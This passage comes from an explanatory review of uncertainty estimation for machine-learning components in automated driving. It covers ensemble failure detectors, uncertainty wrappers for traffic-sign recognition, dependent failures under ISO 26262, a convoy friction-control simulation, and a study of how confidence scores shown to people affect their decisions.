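All four detected most failures, but the ensembles gave far fewer false alarms. Failures were harder to detect further in advance. The ensemble of five detected all of them one second ahead and 84% three seconds ahead, which the researchers consider enough time to react at 30 miles per hour. These figures may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the best settings using the same simulations.

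Grewal and colleagues report the share of alarms that were real rather than a measured false-alarm rate. This share depends on how common failures are, and the test was designed to include many failures. If there were ten times as much safe driving for every failure, with the same detection and false-alarm rates, the share would fall from 37% to about 6% for MC dropout and from 78% to about 26% for the ensemble of five.

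### Uncertainty wrappers

Unlike Aravantinos and Schlicht, Kläs and Sembach (2019) give the number a definite meaning. Their *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* describes a separate component that adds an uncertainty to each of the base model's outputs without changing the model. This uncertainty is an upper bound on the probability of error, as in the study of vehicles driving in convoy.

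Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, built a wrapper for a network that recognises traffic signs:

1. Record conditions that affect image quality, such as rain, darkness, motion blur or dirt on the lens.
2. Train a decision tree to divide the images into groups with similar error rates.
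3. Count the errors in each group on separate labelled data, with at least 200 images per group.
4. Give every new image the upper bound on its group's error rate, at 99.9% confidence.

The groups are reference classes that an engineer can inspect. A wrapper can also check whether the model is being used where its developers intended, for example by comparing the car's location with the country the model was built for. Outside that scope, Kläs and Sembach have no representative data, so they assume the model is never correct.

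An upper bound is more cautious than the probability in Chow's rule. If a group has 200 independent images and no errors, the bound at 99.9% confidence is 3.4%, although the failure rate is probably below 1%. An operator with a threshold of 1% would hand over every image in that group. But the bound can be too low if the labelled images aren't independent, and the traffic-sign data included many altered images of the same 392 signs.

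### Combining failure probabilities

Engineers often add a second component so that the system fails only if both components fail. If each fails 1% of the time, multiplying the rates gives 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. This is correct only if the failures are independent. In general,

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first fails).

If the second component fails in half of the cases where the first does, both fail 0.5% of the time, which is 50 times the product of their failure rates. A shared cause is enough to produce such dependence. Suppose neither component ever fails by day, each fails 10% of the time at night, and a tenth of the driving is at night. Each then has an overall failure rate of 1%. Even if their failures at night are independent of each other, both fail in 10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1% of cases, which is ten times the product.

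Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* defines dependent failures as those whose joint probability is not the product of their separate probabilities. ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), lets engineers relax the requirements on redundant components only if the components are sufficiently independent. The standard gives the example of a system that compares two temperature sensors and reports a fault if they differ by 5 °C or more. If both sensors go wrong in the same way, the difference stays small and the system detects nothing. Ensembles have the same weakness when their members share an error.

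Errors in several predictions from one network can share causes too. In the traffic-sign study, the car photographed each sign ten times as it approached, and the system took a majority vote over the network's predictions so far. The network misread 7.9% of single images, and the vote was still wrong 3.7% of the time after ten images. If the single-image errors had been independent, the vote after ten images would have been wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

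Groß and colleagues also tried multiplying the uncertainties of successive images. Three images with an uncertainty of 5% each would give a combined uncertainty of 0.0125%. The results were highly overconfident because rain or a dirty lens affects every image in the series. Using the highest uncertainty in the series avoided this but was far too cautious.

A wrapper that learned the error rate of the vote directly from labelled series did better. It used information such as how many predictions on earlier images matched the current answer. Its Brier score was 0.036, against 0.049 for multiplying the uncertainties and 0.059 for taking the highest one. In 66% of cases, it gave an upper bound of 0.72% on the probability of error.

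### What a full distribution adds to an alarm

The convoy study by Groß and colleagues compared an alarm with a full set of probabilities. Without an estimate of the road friction under the leading vehicle, their simulated controller has to assume the highest possible value and keep the longest gap.

One design works like an alarm. The model supplies a friction estimate and the uncertainty that it is too low. If that uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the controller uses the worst case instead. In the other design, the model supplies the uncertainty for every possible friction value, and the controller picks the lowest value whose uncertainty is acceptable. Tests also included a threshold that changed with the situation, accepting an uncertainty of 1 in 100,000 when a driver is supervising and 1 in a million otherwise.

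The table shows the average gap the controller required with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds.

| Design | Required gap |
|---|---|
| Always assume the worst case | 14.7 m |
| Estimate with one fixed uncertainty for all situations | 13.7 m |
| Alarm, fixed threshold | 12.6 m |
| Full distribution, fixed threshold | 10.6 m |
| Full distribution, threshold depends on supervision | 10.4 m |

The alarm shortened the gap by 14%, and the full distribution with a varying threshold shortened it by 29%. With an alarm, the controller can only accept or discard the estimate, whereas the distribution lets it add just enough margin. With a reaction time of 0.8 seconds, closer to a human driver's, the best design shortened the gap by only 13%, because most of the gap is then needed to cover the delay before braking.

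These savings assume that the probabilities are right. Groß and colleagues drew the friction errors from bell curves they had chosen themselves, so the simulation shows the value of accurate probabilities without showing that a real model can supply them. It would take about three million independent cases without a failure to support a failure rate of 1 in a million with data. Groß and colleagues also leave open how to handle dependence between successive estimates and between different models.

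### Showing the number to people

When a person makes the final decision, the score helps only if it changes that person's judgment in the right cases. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) asked 272 people to judge whether individuals earned more than $80,000 a year. Most had help from a model that was right 80% of the time. Some were also shown how often the model had been right about similar individuals, as grouped by a decision tree.

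| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No model | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |
| Prediction and the model's own confidence | 82.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without a model. Seeing accuracy on similar cases therefore seems to have helped more than seeing overall accuracy, though the gap between the groups shown each is small. Accuracy on similar cases did no better than the model's own confidence, which doesn't require a second model. No group saw a simple alarm, so the results don't show whether one would have helped as much.

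Showing people a number for each case also made them more likely to follow some of the model's mistakes. The cases were chosen so that half of these mistakes came with a misleadingly high score. On those, people who saw the model's confidence had 2.8 times the odds of following the wrong prediction, compared with people who saw only the prediction. For people who saw the accuracy on similar cases, the odds were 1.9 times as high, but the difference between the confidence and accuracy groups was not significant. When the score was rightly low, both groups were less likely to follow the wrong prediction than people who saw no score.

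*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), an article for physicians by the same team and a colleague, states the result more strongly. Its abstract attributes the improvement to information about similar cases, which it calls "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident". But in the original data, people were more likely to follow the AI's confident mistakes when they saw that information than when they saw only the prediction.
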